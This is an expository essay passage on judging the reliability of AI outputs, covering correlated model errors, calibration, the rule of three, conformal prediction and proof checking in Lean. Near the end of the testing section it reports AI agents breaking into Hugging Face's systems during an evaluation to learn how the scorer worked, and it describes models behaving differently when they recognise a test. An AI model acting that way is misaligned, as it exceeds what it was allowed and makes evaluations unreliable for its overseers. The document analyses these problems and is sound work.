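The same reply works for certificates. The parent's doubts about the testing company, its auditor and the auditor's auditor affect the probability that the report is true only through c, the probability that the first certificate is right. Since c lies between 0 and 1, the report's probability stays between 80% and 99%, even with an endless series of doubts or certificates. This range assumes that the parent has good grounds for the 80%. Multiplying the probabilities of the links is correct in the special case where the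 conclusion can't be true if any link fails, such as a bet that pays only if four horses all win.

Millican's more basic objection to Hume is that nobody has to keep going to higher levels. Suppose the person solving a quadratic equation will lose $1,000 if their answer is wrong. Their 95% record makes insurance against a mistake worth $50. If they then learn from independent feedback that they usually overestimate their record by three percentage points, they should pay up to $80, but their answer to the equation stays the same. Without such feedback, they have no basis for the next judgement, and at still higher levels it is hard even to say what they would be judging.

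Millican also discusses a reply by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued that a favourable judgement about one's own reliability should strengthen the original belief, even if that judgement is only probable. The certificate example supports Reid. A parent who gives the 99% figure an even chance of being right is 89.5% confident in the report. If a fallible certificate raises that chance to 95%, their confidence rises to 98.05%. But Reid also advised anyone who suspects a mistake to re-examine the evidence for the original judgement, which would help the parent more than another certificate.

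### Why a system can't certify itself

A parent without a certificate might try to establish the system's reliability from its own reports. The system flags bottle 1, so the parent concludes that bottle 1 is bad and that the system was right to flag it. They do the same for 1,000 bottles and conclude that the system was right every time. This procedure, known as *bootstrapping*, is worthless because a system that flagged bottles by coin toss would get the same perfect score.

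The philosopher Jonathan Vogel objected to reliabilism with the example of a driver reading a petrol gauge. If the driver can gain knowledge from a reliable gauge with no idea whether it is reliable, they seem able to learn that it is reliable just by reading it over and over. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which someone can gain knowledge from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Philosophers disagree about which step to reject, but hardly anyone thinks the driver has learned that the gauge works.

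When the parent grades the system's reports against those same reports, the system is certain to get a perfect score whether or not it is reliable. In the odds calculation used earlier for flagged samples, that score therefore multiplies the odds of reliability by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

A system's outputs can still be evidence *against* it. If it flags one half of a well-mixed bottle but not the other, at least one of the two reports is wrong. Consistent results give some reason for confidence because they rule out a system that answers at random. But they don't rule out a steady bias, such as an electrode that always reads too high. The parent needs information from outside the system to detect that. Millican makes a similar point about a program that solves equations and then grades its own solutions. Without outside input, it would have to use the same methods again to assess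 its grading.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

A second AI model looks like a convenient source of outside information. Suppose two models each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and they agree on an answer. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions and both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Among the answers they agree on, the share of errors is

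0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.9025) ≈ 0.28%.

Now suppose that the second model errs on 60% of the questions that the first one gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 3% of questions. Each is wrong alone on another 2%, so both are right on 93%, and the share of errors among agreed answers is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.93) ≈ 3.1%.

| How often the second model errs where the first does | Questions on which they agree | Errors among agreed answers |
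| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (independent) | 90.5% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 92% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 96% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% |

If the models' mistakes are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 19, from 19 to 1 up to 361 to 1. If 60% of their mistakes overlap, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. The models also agree more often when their mistakes overlap, so someone who sees them agree on nearly everything could easily take the agreement as a good sign.

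### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how language models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

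The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, whereas the 60% in the table is how often the second model errs when the first does. On yes-or-no questions, two models that both err always choose the same wrong answer, because there is only one. With more options, the error rate among agreed answers depends on both percentages. If two models that each err 5% of the time are both wrong on 3% of questions, and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, then 1.9% of their agreed answers are wrong. If they chose at random among three wrong answers, the figure would be 1.1%.

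Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The second finding is more worrying because someone who picks the two best models for a cross-check may get less independent answers than they expect.

The overlap also distorts grading. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and when both make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked some correct answers wrong.

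More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were independent and each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right on more than 99% of yes-or-no questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

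*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not the same questions. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, if the errors of the two yes-or-no models were correlated at 0.77, about 4% of their agreed answers would be wrong, hardly better than the 5% for one model alone.

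### When a model states its own confidence

Language models can also attach a confidence level to their answers. A model is *calibrated* if 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, and likewise for its other confidence levels. Only outside tests can show whether a model is calibrated. If it is, its confidence levels help with the reference class problem, because they sort answers into classes with different accuracy rates. But if the parent received an answer with 95% confidence, they would still not know whether it was among the 5% that are wrong.

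ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models had to give a probability with each answer. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while a right one costs only 0.01. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would expect 0.1875.

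Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than a guesser who says "50%" every time, which would score 0.25. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It gave nearly all of its answers a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%, and was badly overconfident about spatial questions and the wording of books.

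The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of questions, and it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer. But its actual score is better, so its stated confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is thin because the two leading models have the same score to three decimal places.

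Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities the models assigned to their own output.

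A model's internals can indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but this signal was almost unrelated to the internal pattern behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made it considerably more accurate. Developers and others with access to a model's internals can make this adjustment, but a parent who can only type questions into a chatbot cannot.

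## What testing a system on known cases establishes

Even if a system makes no wrong reports in a test on samples with known lead content, that result only puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to be wrong later.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system gets n test cases right in a row. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a clean run improbable, so statisticians rule out every p that would make it less than 5% probable. To find the cut-off, set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and take logarithms:

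n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the upper limit p, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A limit of 1% takes 300 tests without an error, and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. A single error in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

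The 95% is a statistical guarantee about the method. If engineers apply the rule to many systems, the limit will be too low for at most about 5% of them. The 95% isn't the probability that a system with a clean run is below the limit, and treating it as that is the same base rate fallacy as in the bottle example. Suppose that 100 sensor models are on sale, 95 with an error rate of 1% and five with a rate of 0.1%, and that each takes a test with 300 cases. On average, 4.7 of the 95 and 3.7 of the five will have a clean run. More than half of the models that pass therefore have the 1% rate, which is just above the exact limit of 0.994% that their clean runs seem to establish.

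The rule also assumes that engineers report every attempt. If they test 20 versions of the system, each with a 1% error rate, on separate sets of 300 cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one version makes no errors.

A test with no errors may also include very few of the cases that matter. In the town where 1% of samples are bad, 300 random samples contain only about three bad ones. If there are exactly three and the system flags them all, the same calculation shows only that it misses fewer than 63% of bad samples. To get that limit down to 1%, the engineers would need 300 bad samples, so they would have to test about 30,000 random ones or collect contaminated water on purpose.

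One wrong report refutes the claim that the system is never wrong, but no number of right ones proves it while there are cases left to test. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) describes a view of science based on this asymmetry, in which tests can reject a hypothesis but never really establish it.

### Testing every case

The exception is a domain small enough to test completely. Suppose one part of the water system is a short program that takes the estimated ppb, a whole number from 0 to 500, and reports whether it exceeds 10. An engineer runs all 501 inputs and finds that every output is correct:

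- The program gives the correct output for 0, for 1, and so on up to 500.
- It can't receive any other input.
- So the program gives the correct output for every input it can receive.

This inference is valid. It isn't inductive, because it leaves no unobserved cases. But the first premise goes slightly beyond what the engineer observed, which was one run of each input. For it to cover later runs, somebody must also establish that the program always gives the same output for the same input and that the computer doesn't malfunction. Language models often don't meet the first condition because they usually choose their words partly at random. Even if the short program works perfectly, the estimate it receives is as doubtful as before.

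Most domains are too large to test every case. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If a sensor trace consists of 100 readings with 1,000 possible levels each, there are 10^300 possible traces. Testing almost every case is not enough either, because a system that has passed tests on 500 of its 501 possible inputs could still be wrong on the last one.

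### Conformal prediction

When engineers can't test every case, they can still use the tested ones to attach a margin of error to each new output. *Conformal prediction* is a general method for this, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for many kinds of output. Suppose the water system estimates how much lead each sample contains, and the town wants a range around the estimate that includes the true value 90% of the time:

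1. Engineers take 99 bottles that played no part in building the system and have a laboratory measure them. These are the *calibration cases*.
2. They give each bottle a *score* that is higher the further off the system was. Here it is the difference between the system's estimate and the laboratory's figure.
3. They sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the *threshold*. Suppose it is 3 ppb.
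4. For a new bottle, the system reports every value within 3 ppb of its estimate. An estimate of 14 ppb becomes a range from 11 to 17.

If all 100 bottles come from the same source, the new bottle's unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among their scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it falls within the threshold, and the range includes the true value.

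The probability that the range includes the true value is its *coverage*. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the coverage is at least 1 − α. This holds however bad the system is, but a bad system produces wide ranges. If the sensor is nearly useless, the threshold might be 40 ppb, and the range for the parent's sample would be 0 to 54 ppb.

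### Coverage is an average

The 90% is an average over cases like the calibration ones, so it may not hold for a particular group of them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of the older ones.

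The parent could be in the same position. With 90% coverage, 1,000 out of 10,000 ranges can miss the true value. If only 100 of the ranges lie entirely above 10 ppb, as the parent's does, all 100 could be among those 1,000.

The stated coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, so the true coverage with any one set can be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives a true coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, it could easily be 85% or 94%.

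The engineers can calibrate separately for groups, such as houses with lead pipes and houses without. Each group then has its own 90% coverage if it has enough calibration cases. A group with fewer than nine gets an infinitely wide range. But the engineers can't keep narrowing the groups until the statistical guarantee applies to a single bottle. Barber and colleagues restate a proof for inputs that vary continuously, with no assumptions about how they relate to the true values. Under those conditions, a method with 90% coverage for nearly every individual input must produce ranges with infinite average width. Without such assumptions, the relationship between inputs and true values could change abruptly at exactly the input being tested.

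Barber and colleagues also examine a compromise that requires 95% coverage in every subgroup making up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, because errors in 0.5% of all cases can't amount to more than 5% of any such subgroup. They prove that no method does essentially better without further assumptions. Given enough data, methods can do much better if they assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, but that assumption is a version of the Resemblance Thesis, and the calibration cases don't entail it.

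### Filtering claims out of generated text

A chatbot's answer has no numerical range, but removing claims can make it less likely to contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction in this way to GPT-4. They split its answer to a question into separate claims and scored each one. In one version, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, and a claim's score was the number of new answers that contained it.

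Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false by hand. For each answer, they found the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims were true. They used these cut-offs to choose a threshold, much as the engineers did with the 99 scores. In a new answer, the method deletes every claim that scores below the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the probability that everything left is true is at least 1 − α.

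With an 80% target, the proportion of short biographies without a false claim rose from about a quarter to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. In one example, a paragraph on the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to little more than his dates, his occupation and the region he came from. The data set had only 50 answers of each type, and the results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

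Deleting claims separately is less suitable for reasoning, because later steps rely on earlier ones. A step that sets two quantities equal makes no sense if the filter has removed one of them. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore map the dependencies between steps and keep a step only if they also keep the steps it needs. On mathematics problems, they reached 90% on this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

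Filtered answers can also be too short to be useful. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that developers often have a language model rewrite the claims left after filtering as fluent text, which may introduce new falsehoods. It proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them afterwards. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) still filters claims, and its coverage holds only on average.

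In the extreme case, the filter deletes the whole answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual because it contains no false claims. If 60% of answers are empty and three quarters of the rest are free of errors, the system meets a 90% target (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9), but a non-empty answer has only a 75% chance of being entirely true. Chen and colleagues found that filtering to high targets left many answers empty or nearly so.

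Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a system gets 24% of questions wrong, and its developer wants at most 10% of the answers it gives to be wrong. The best it could do is decline only questions that it would have got wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, it has to decline 156, which leaves 84 wrong answers among 844. In general, a system with error rate μ and target α must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

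of the questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, discusses this limit, and uses it to explain why many combinations of model and task can't meet a strict target without declining a large share of cases. Real systems have to decline more than the minimum because they can't tell exactly which answers are wrong. A developer can work out the minimum before choosing any method, and may find that a better model is the only practical solution.

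### Correcting an estimate for a whole town

A utility often doesn't need to know which samples are bad, only how many. Suppose a less accurate version of the water system flags 12% of 10,000 samples in a neighbouring town. Reporting that 12% are bad would be a mistake, because the system makes errors. The utility also has a laboratory test another 500 random samples from the town. The system flags 11% of these, but only 9% are bad, so it overestimates the share by two percentage points. Subtracting that from the larger figure gives

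12% − (11% − 9%) = 10%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this correction into a general method and show how to calculate its margin of error. The margin depends on how often the system and the laboratory disagree. Suppose that among the 500 samples, the system wrongly flags 15 good ones and misses five bad ones. A 95% confidence interval is then

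10% ± 1.96 × √(0.0396/500 + 0.1056/10,000) ≈ 10% ± 1.9%.

The first fraction comes from the errors in the 500 samples and the second from the flags in the 10,000.

| Method | Estimated share of bad samples | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's flags alone | 12% | ±0.6 points |
| Laboratory results alone | 9% | ±2.5 points |
| Both, with the correction | 10% | ±1.9 points |

The system's flags give the narrowest margin, but that margin is misleading because it ignores the system's errors. The correction uses the 10,000 cheap reports without assuming they are accurate. To match the corrected margin with laboratory tests alone, the utility would need to test about 910 samples instead of 500.

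The method also works for grading AI systems, with a language model as the grader and human grades as the reference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version that multiplies the model's grades by an adjustable weight. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human grades alone. This is useful because Kim and colleagues found biases in models that grade other models.

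But residents can't use the correction to learn whether their own untested samples are bad. It lowers the estimated number of bad samples among the 10,000 from 1,200 to 1,000, so the utility can budget for about 1,000 contaminated taps. Going by the errors in the 500, roughly 300 flags were false and 100 bad samples went unflagged, but the correction doesn't show which ones.

### When later cases differ from the tests

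All of these methods assume that the test cases resemble later cases. The reference class problem arises here too, since cases can be alike in some ways and not in others. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on GPT-4's claims and then applied it to another model's claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Factuality also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data restored factuality to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

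Kotte applied thresholds from one data set to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The error rate among the emitted answers still exceeded the target in 14 of them. These were hard cases, and the models were fairly small by current standards. When the data changed gradually, adjusting the threshold in response to feedback cut violations of the target from 60% to 4%, but this works only if somebody keeps checking the outputs.

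Engineers can look for differences within the data they have. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters whose first model gave income the same effect on voting in every state. Plotting the survey data against this model showed that it was wrong, because the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Engineers could likewise plot the water system's errors by street, pipe material and month before combining them into one error rate. The errors might cluster in one district. Even if the engineers find no differences, the water could still change next year.

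Test cases can also be unrepresentative because the system has seen them before. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A model that remembers a solution may do much worse on a new problem of the same difficulty.

### Errors in the answer key

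A test also needs correct answers to compare the outputs with. Suppose the laboratory has mislabelled six of 300 samples, and the system's outputs match every label. The rule of three would put the system's error rate below 1%, but its true error rate on the test is 2%, because it got the six mislabelled samples wrong. A system that made no errors would have scored only 98% against these labels.

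This problem affects prominent tests of AI systems, such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on the earlier version therefore partly measured how models responded to faulty questions or answers.

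SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code by running automatic tests on it. An OpenAI audit released in February 2026 examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That percentage probably doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems with many failures. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. These flaws make a model's score too low, but the score can also be too high if the model makes the same errors as the answer key.

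### When a system can recognise a test

Finally, a test is a guide to later use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. A mercury thermometer works the same way in a laboratory and a kitchen, but an AI model may respond differently to test questions because they are often tidier than real ones.

A recent incident suggests that AI agents sometimes act on the fact that they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents that try to learn how they are scored are evidently treating their task as a test. The incident doesn't show how often models recognise tests, or how differently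 they would behave outside one.

Testing could miss even a large difference between a system's error rates in tests and in use. Suppose a system is wrong in 0.1% of the cases that it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises all 300 test cases, it has a 74% chance of making no errors on them. The rule of three would then put its error rate below 1%, although the rate in use is 5%. If the engineers disguise 60 of the cases so that the system doesn't recognise them as tests, the chance of no errors falls to about 4%.

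A utility doesn't need to disguise its test bottles if it chooses them after the system has reported on them. It lets the system process residents' bottles as usual, then picks some at random and sends them to the laboratory. The system can't treat those bottles differently unless something reveals the choice in advance. They also contain the water that residents drink, so they resemble the other bottles from the same period better than specially prepared samples would.

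## Checking a mathematical output with a proof checker

In mathematics, people can often check the very output they care about. By contrast, a utility that sends random bottles to a laboratory learns how often its system is wrong, but remains unsure about the bottles it didn't send. Suppose a chatbot says that 83 divides 8,051. Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051, which proves the claim no matter how often the chatbot gets arithmetic wrong, and is quicker than looking up its record.

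The equation "83 × 97 = 8,051" is about the numbers, unlike a certificate of the chatbot's reliability, and it entails that 83 is a factor of 8,051. Inductive fallibilism doesn't apply to this inference because it doesn't go from observed cases to unobserved ones. The remaining doubt is whether the person multiplied correctly.

### An answer that anyone can check

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss an example from research that involves strings of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of these strings in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of three in every position. For instance, 00000000, 11111111 and 22222222 can't all belong to the same cap set, because the digits in each position add up to 3. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be, but they know the exact answer only for strings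 of up to six digits.

Researchers had a language model write short programs that construct cap sets. Another program ran and scored these programs, and the model was given earlier ones to build on. This process eventually produced a cap set of 512 strings, larger than the previous record of 496.

The 512 strings can be checked even though nobody can follow how the language model came up with the winning program. For any two different strings, exactly one other string would complete a forbidden triple. So it is enough to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the collection never contains the string that would complete the triple.

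This check establishes that a cap set of size 512 exists, but not that there is no larger one. The second claim is about every other collection of strings, so checking it usually requires a proof.

### How sure an accepted output is

Let g be the probability that a new output is correct, a the probability that the checker accepts a correct output, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. As with the flagged bottles, the probability that an accepted output is correct is

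P[correct | accepted] = (g × a) / (g × a + (1 − g) × f).

Suppose only 10% of a model's proofs are correct, and the checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones. Out of 10 million proofs, it accepts the 1 million correct ones and, on average, nine wrong ones. An accepted proof is therefore about 99.999% likely to be correct, even though most of the model's proofs are wrong.

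| How often the generator is right | Checker accepts 1% of wrong outputs | Checker accepts one in a million | Checker accepts none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.999% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 50% | 100% |

In the last column, f is zero, so the second term of the denominator disappears and the generator's reliability no longer affects the result. A guess that the checker accepts is as trustworthy as an expert's proof. In the other columns, a sufficiently unreliable generator can make an accepted output likely to be wrong, even if f is small.

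A checker that rejects some correct outputs mainly slows the process. If it accepts only half of the correct proofs in the 10% example, an accepted proof is still more than 99.998% likely to be correct, but the model needs about 20 attempts on average, instead of 10, to get a correct proof accepted.

The formula treats f as fixed, but f depends on which wrong outputs the checker receives. A proof with a random slip may almost never pass, while one designed to exploit a fault in the checker may pass every time. Repeated attempts also make a false acceptance more likely. If a model makes a million independent attempts to prove a false statement, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of acceptance, there is a 63% chance that the checker accepts at least one. Neither problem arises if f is zero, because the checker then rejects every wrong output.

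### The dispute over the Four Color Theorem

Philosophers began arguing about computer proofs because of the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, each a finite graph (a network of points joined by lines). A supercomputer took over a month to check them. Duede and Davey describe the task as confirming that four colours are enough for each graph. The program checked a more complicated property, but the difference does not affect the philosophical argument.

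Nobody could read through that much computation. In 1979, Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem therefore depends on a further premise, which Duede and Davey state as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Only experience can support this meta-level assurance, so Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem empirically, like the result of an experiment, and not *a priori*, by reasoning alone.

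Tyler Burge rejected this in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may decide from memory that she has already proved a lemma, and carry on. She relies on her memory, but "my memory is reliable" isn't a premise of her proof. If it were, every mathematical paper would need such premises, and all mathematics would be empirical. Burge thinks that we may rely on memory unless we have a reason to doubt it, and that the remembered reasoning then justifies the lemma.

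Burge says the same about Appel and Haken's program. It did what they would have done, only faster, and they understood what it was doing at every stage. They were therefore entitled to accept its result as long as they had no reason to think it had malfunctioned. Engineers had to test the computer first, but in his view those tests only established that it could carry out the reasoning and weren't part of the reasoning itself.

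Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" gives Burge some support, because using a rule of inference is different from adding a premise about it. But the analogy between a rule and a computer is imperfect, because a computer can go from true premises to a false conclusion, which a valid rule never does.

Burge accepts that the justification is *defeasible*, meaning that later information can remove it. If Appel and Haken learned that a circuit had been failing all month, they would have to withdraw their claim. By the test given earlier, a justification that can be removed in this way is not a guarantee. Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of reason the print-out gives for believing the theorem, but neither has to say that the print-out makes the theorem certain.

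### A network that has never made a mistake

Duede and Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken's program, but they deny that his argument covers modern AI. They imagine a *neural network*, a system that adjusts millions of internal numbers during training. The network learns to tell graphs that can be coloured with four colours from graphs that can't, and it has never made a mistake in tests on new graphs. It then reports that all 1,834 graphs are colourable.

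The system's users can see which graph it is working on but not how it reaches a verdict, so they can't say that it is doing their reasoning for them. Duede and Davey therefore conclude that its record gives only strong inductive support for the theorem.

Even that support may be weaker than it looks, because the theorem depends on all 1,834 verdicts being right. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 0.1%. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that every verdict is right is 0.999^1,834, or about 16%. The network would have to pass roughly 550,000 tests in a row for its record to support a 99% chance.

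A colouring of each graph would be a far more helpful output from the network. Anyone could check that every line joins two points of different colours, so the network's track record would be irrelevant.

Duede and Davey's main proposal extends this idea to proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Suppose an AI system stores a proof as a sequence of small steps, and a separate program confirms that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each step follows by a standard rule. If people understand the checking program as well as Appel and Haken understood theirs, this confirmation gives them a priori knowledge that a correct proof exists, and hence that the theorem is true, even though they can't understand the AI system or survey the proof. The knowledge is still defeasible, since the checking program could malfunction.

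This works best for people who understand the checking program. A mathematician who trusts the program because colleagues do is relying on testimony about its reliability, which is much closer to what Tymoczko describes.

### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. A user first writes a *formal statement* in a language with exact rules, for example that n² + n is even for every whole number n. An AI model then writes a proof, often as a list of instructions that Lean expands into a complete sequence of logical steps.

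A small program called the *kernel* checks the result. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a program declared to return a number doesn't return a word. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code and contrasts it with the tools that generate proofs, which don't need to be reliable because the kernel should reject any invalid proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project where no person reviewed any of the proofs, because trust in them depended only on the kernel and the formal statements.

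Using a proof checker therefore replaces a premise about the model with several others: that the formal statement means what people think it means, that the axioms are acceptable, that the checker's kernel has no relevant bug, and that the hardware ran the kernel correctly.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the statement it receives. Someone who wants to prove that "at most 1% of flagged samples are good" might write "at most 1% of good samples get flagged" instead. Lean would accept a correct proof of the second claim, even though that proof doesn't establish the first.

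The largest doubt can easily be whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it doesn't, and a one-in-a-million chance that the proof is wrong even though the checker accepted it. By Adams's rule, the intended claim is at least about 99% likely to be true. Making the kernel a thousand times more reliable would hardly change that figure, but a careful second reading of the statement might.

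Translating a whole written proof is harder than translating one statement. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently replaced the wrong factors with the right ones and produced a valid proof. Lean's acceptance was correct because the theorem is true, but anyone who took it as approval of the written argument would have been wrong.

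They found similar mismatches in a much more prominent case. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof and announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one lemma, the paper bounds m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean version needs m + 5, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's and reaches a different bound.

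Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the paper still needs ordinary review.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do. That rules out a method that works for every text, but a particular statement may still be easy to translate. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can often check only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

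### The axioms

Lean's proofs depend on its *type theory*, the system of rules that the kernel applies, and usually on three standard axioms. If these contained a contradiction, Lean could prove any statement.

According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a proof in a consistent theory is enough to guarantee a claim that every number passes a test a computer could carry out. One such claim is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation would prove that it was. A theory that also proved the claim would then contradict itself. Other claims need more than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove something false, such as that a certain program eventually stops when in fact it runs forever.

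Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this sort can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then the same doubt applies to the stronger theory. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms partly because the axioms seem plausible and partly because decades of heavy use have revealed no contradiction. The second reason is inductive, but it is very good evidence, and the doubt it leaves is probably much smaller than the doubt about translation.

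### Bugs in the kernel

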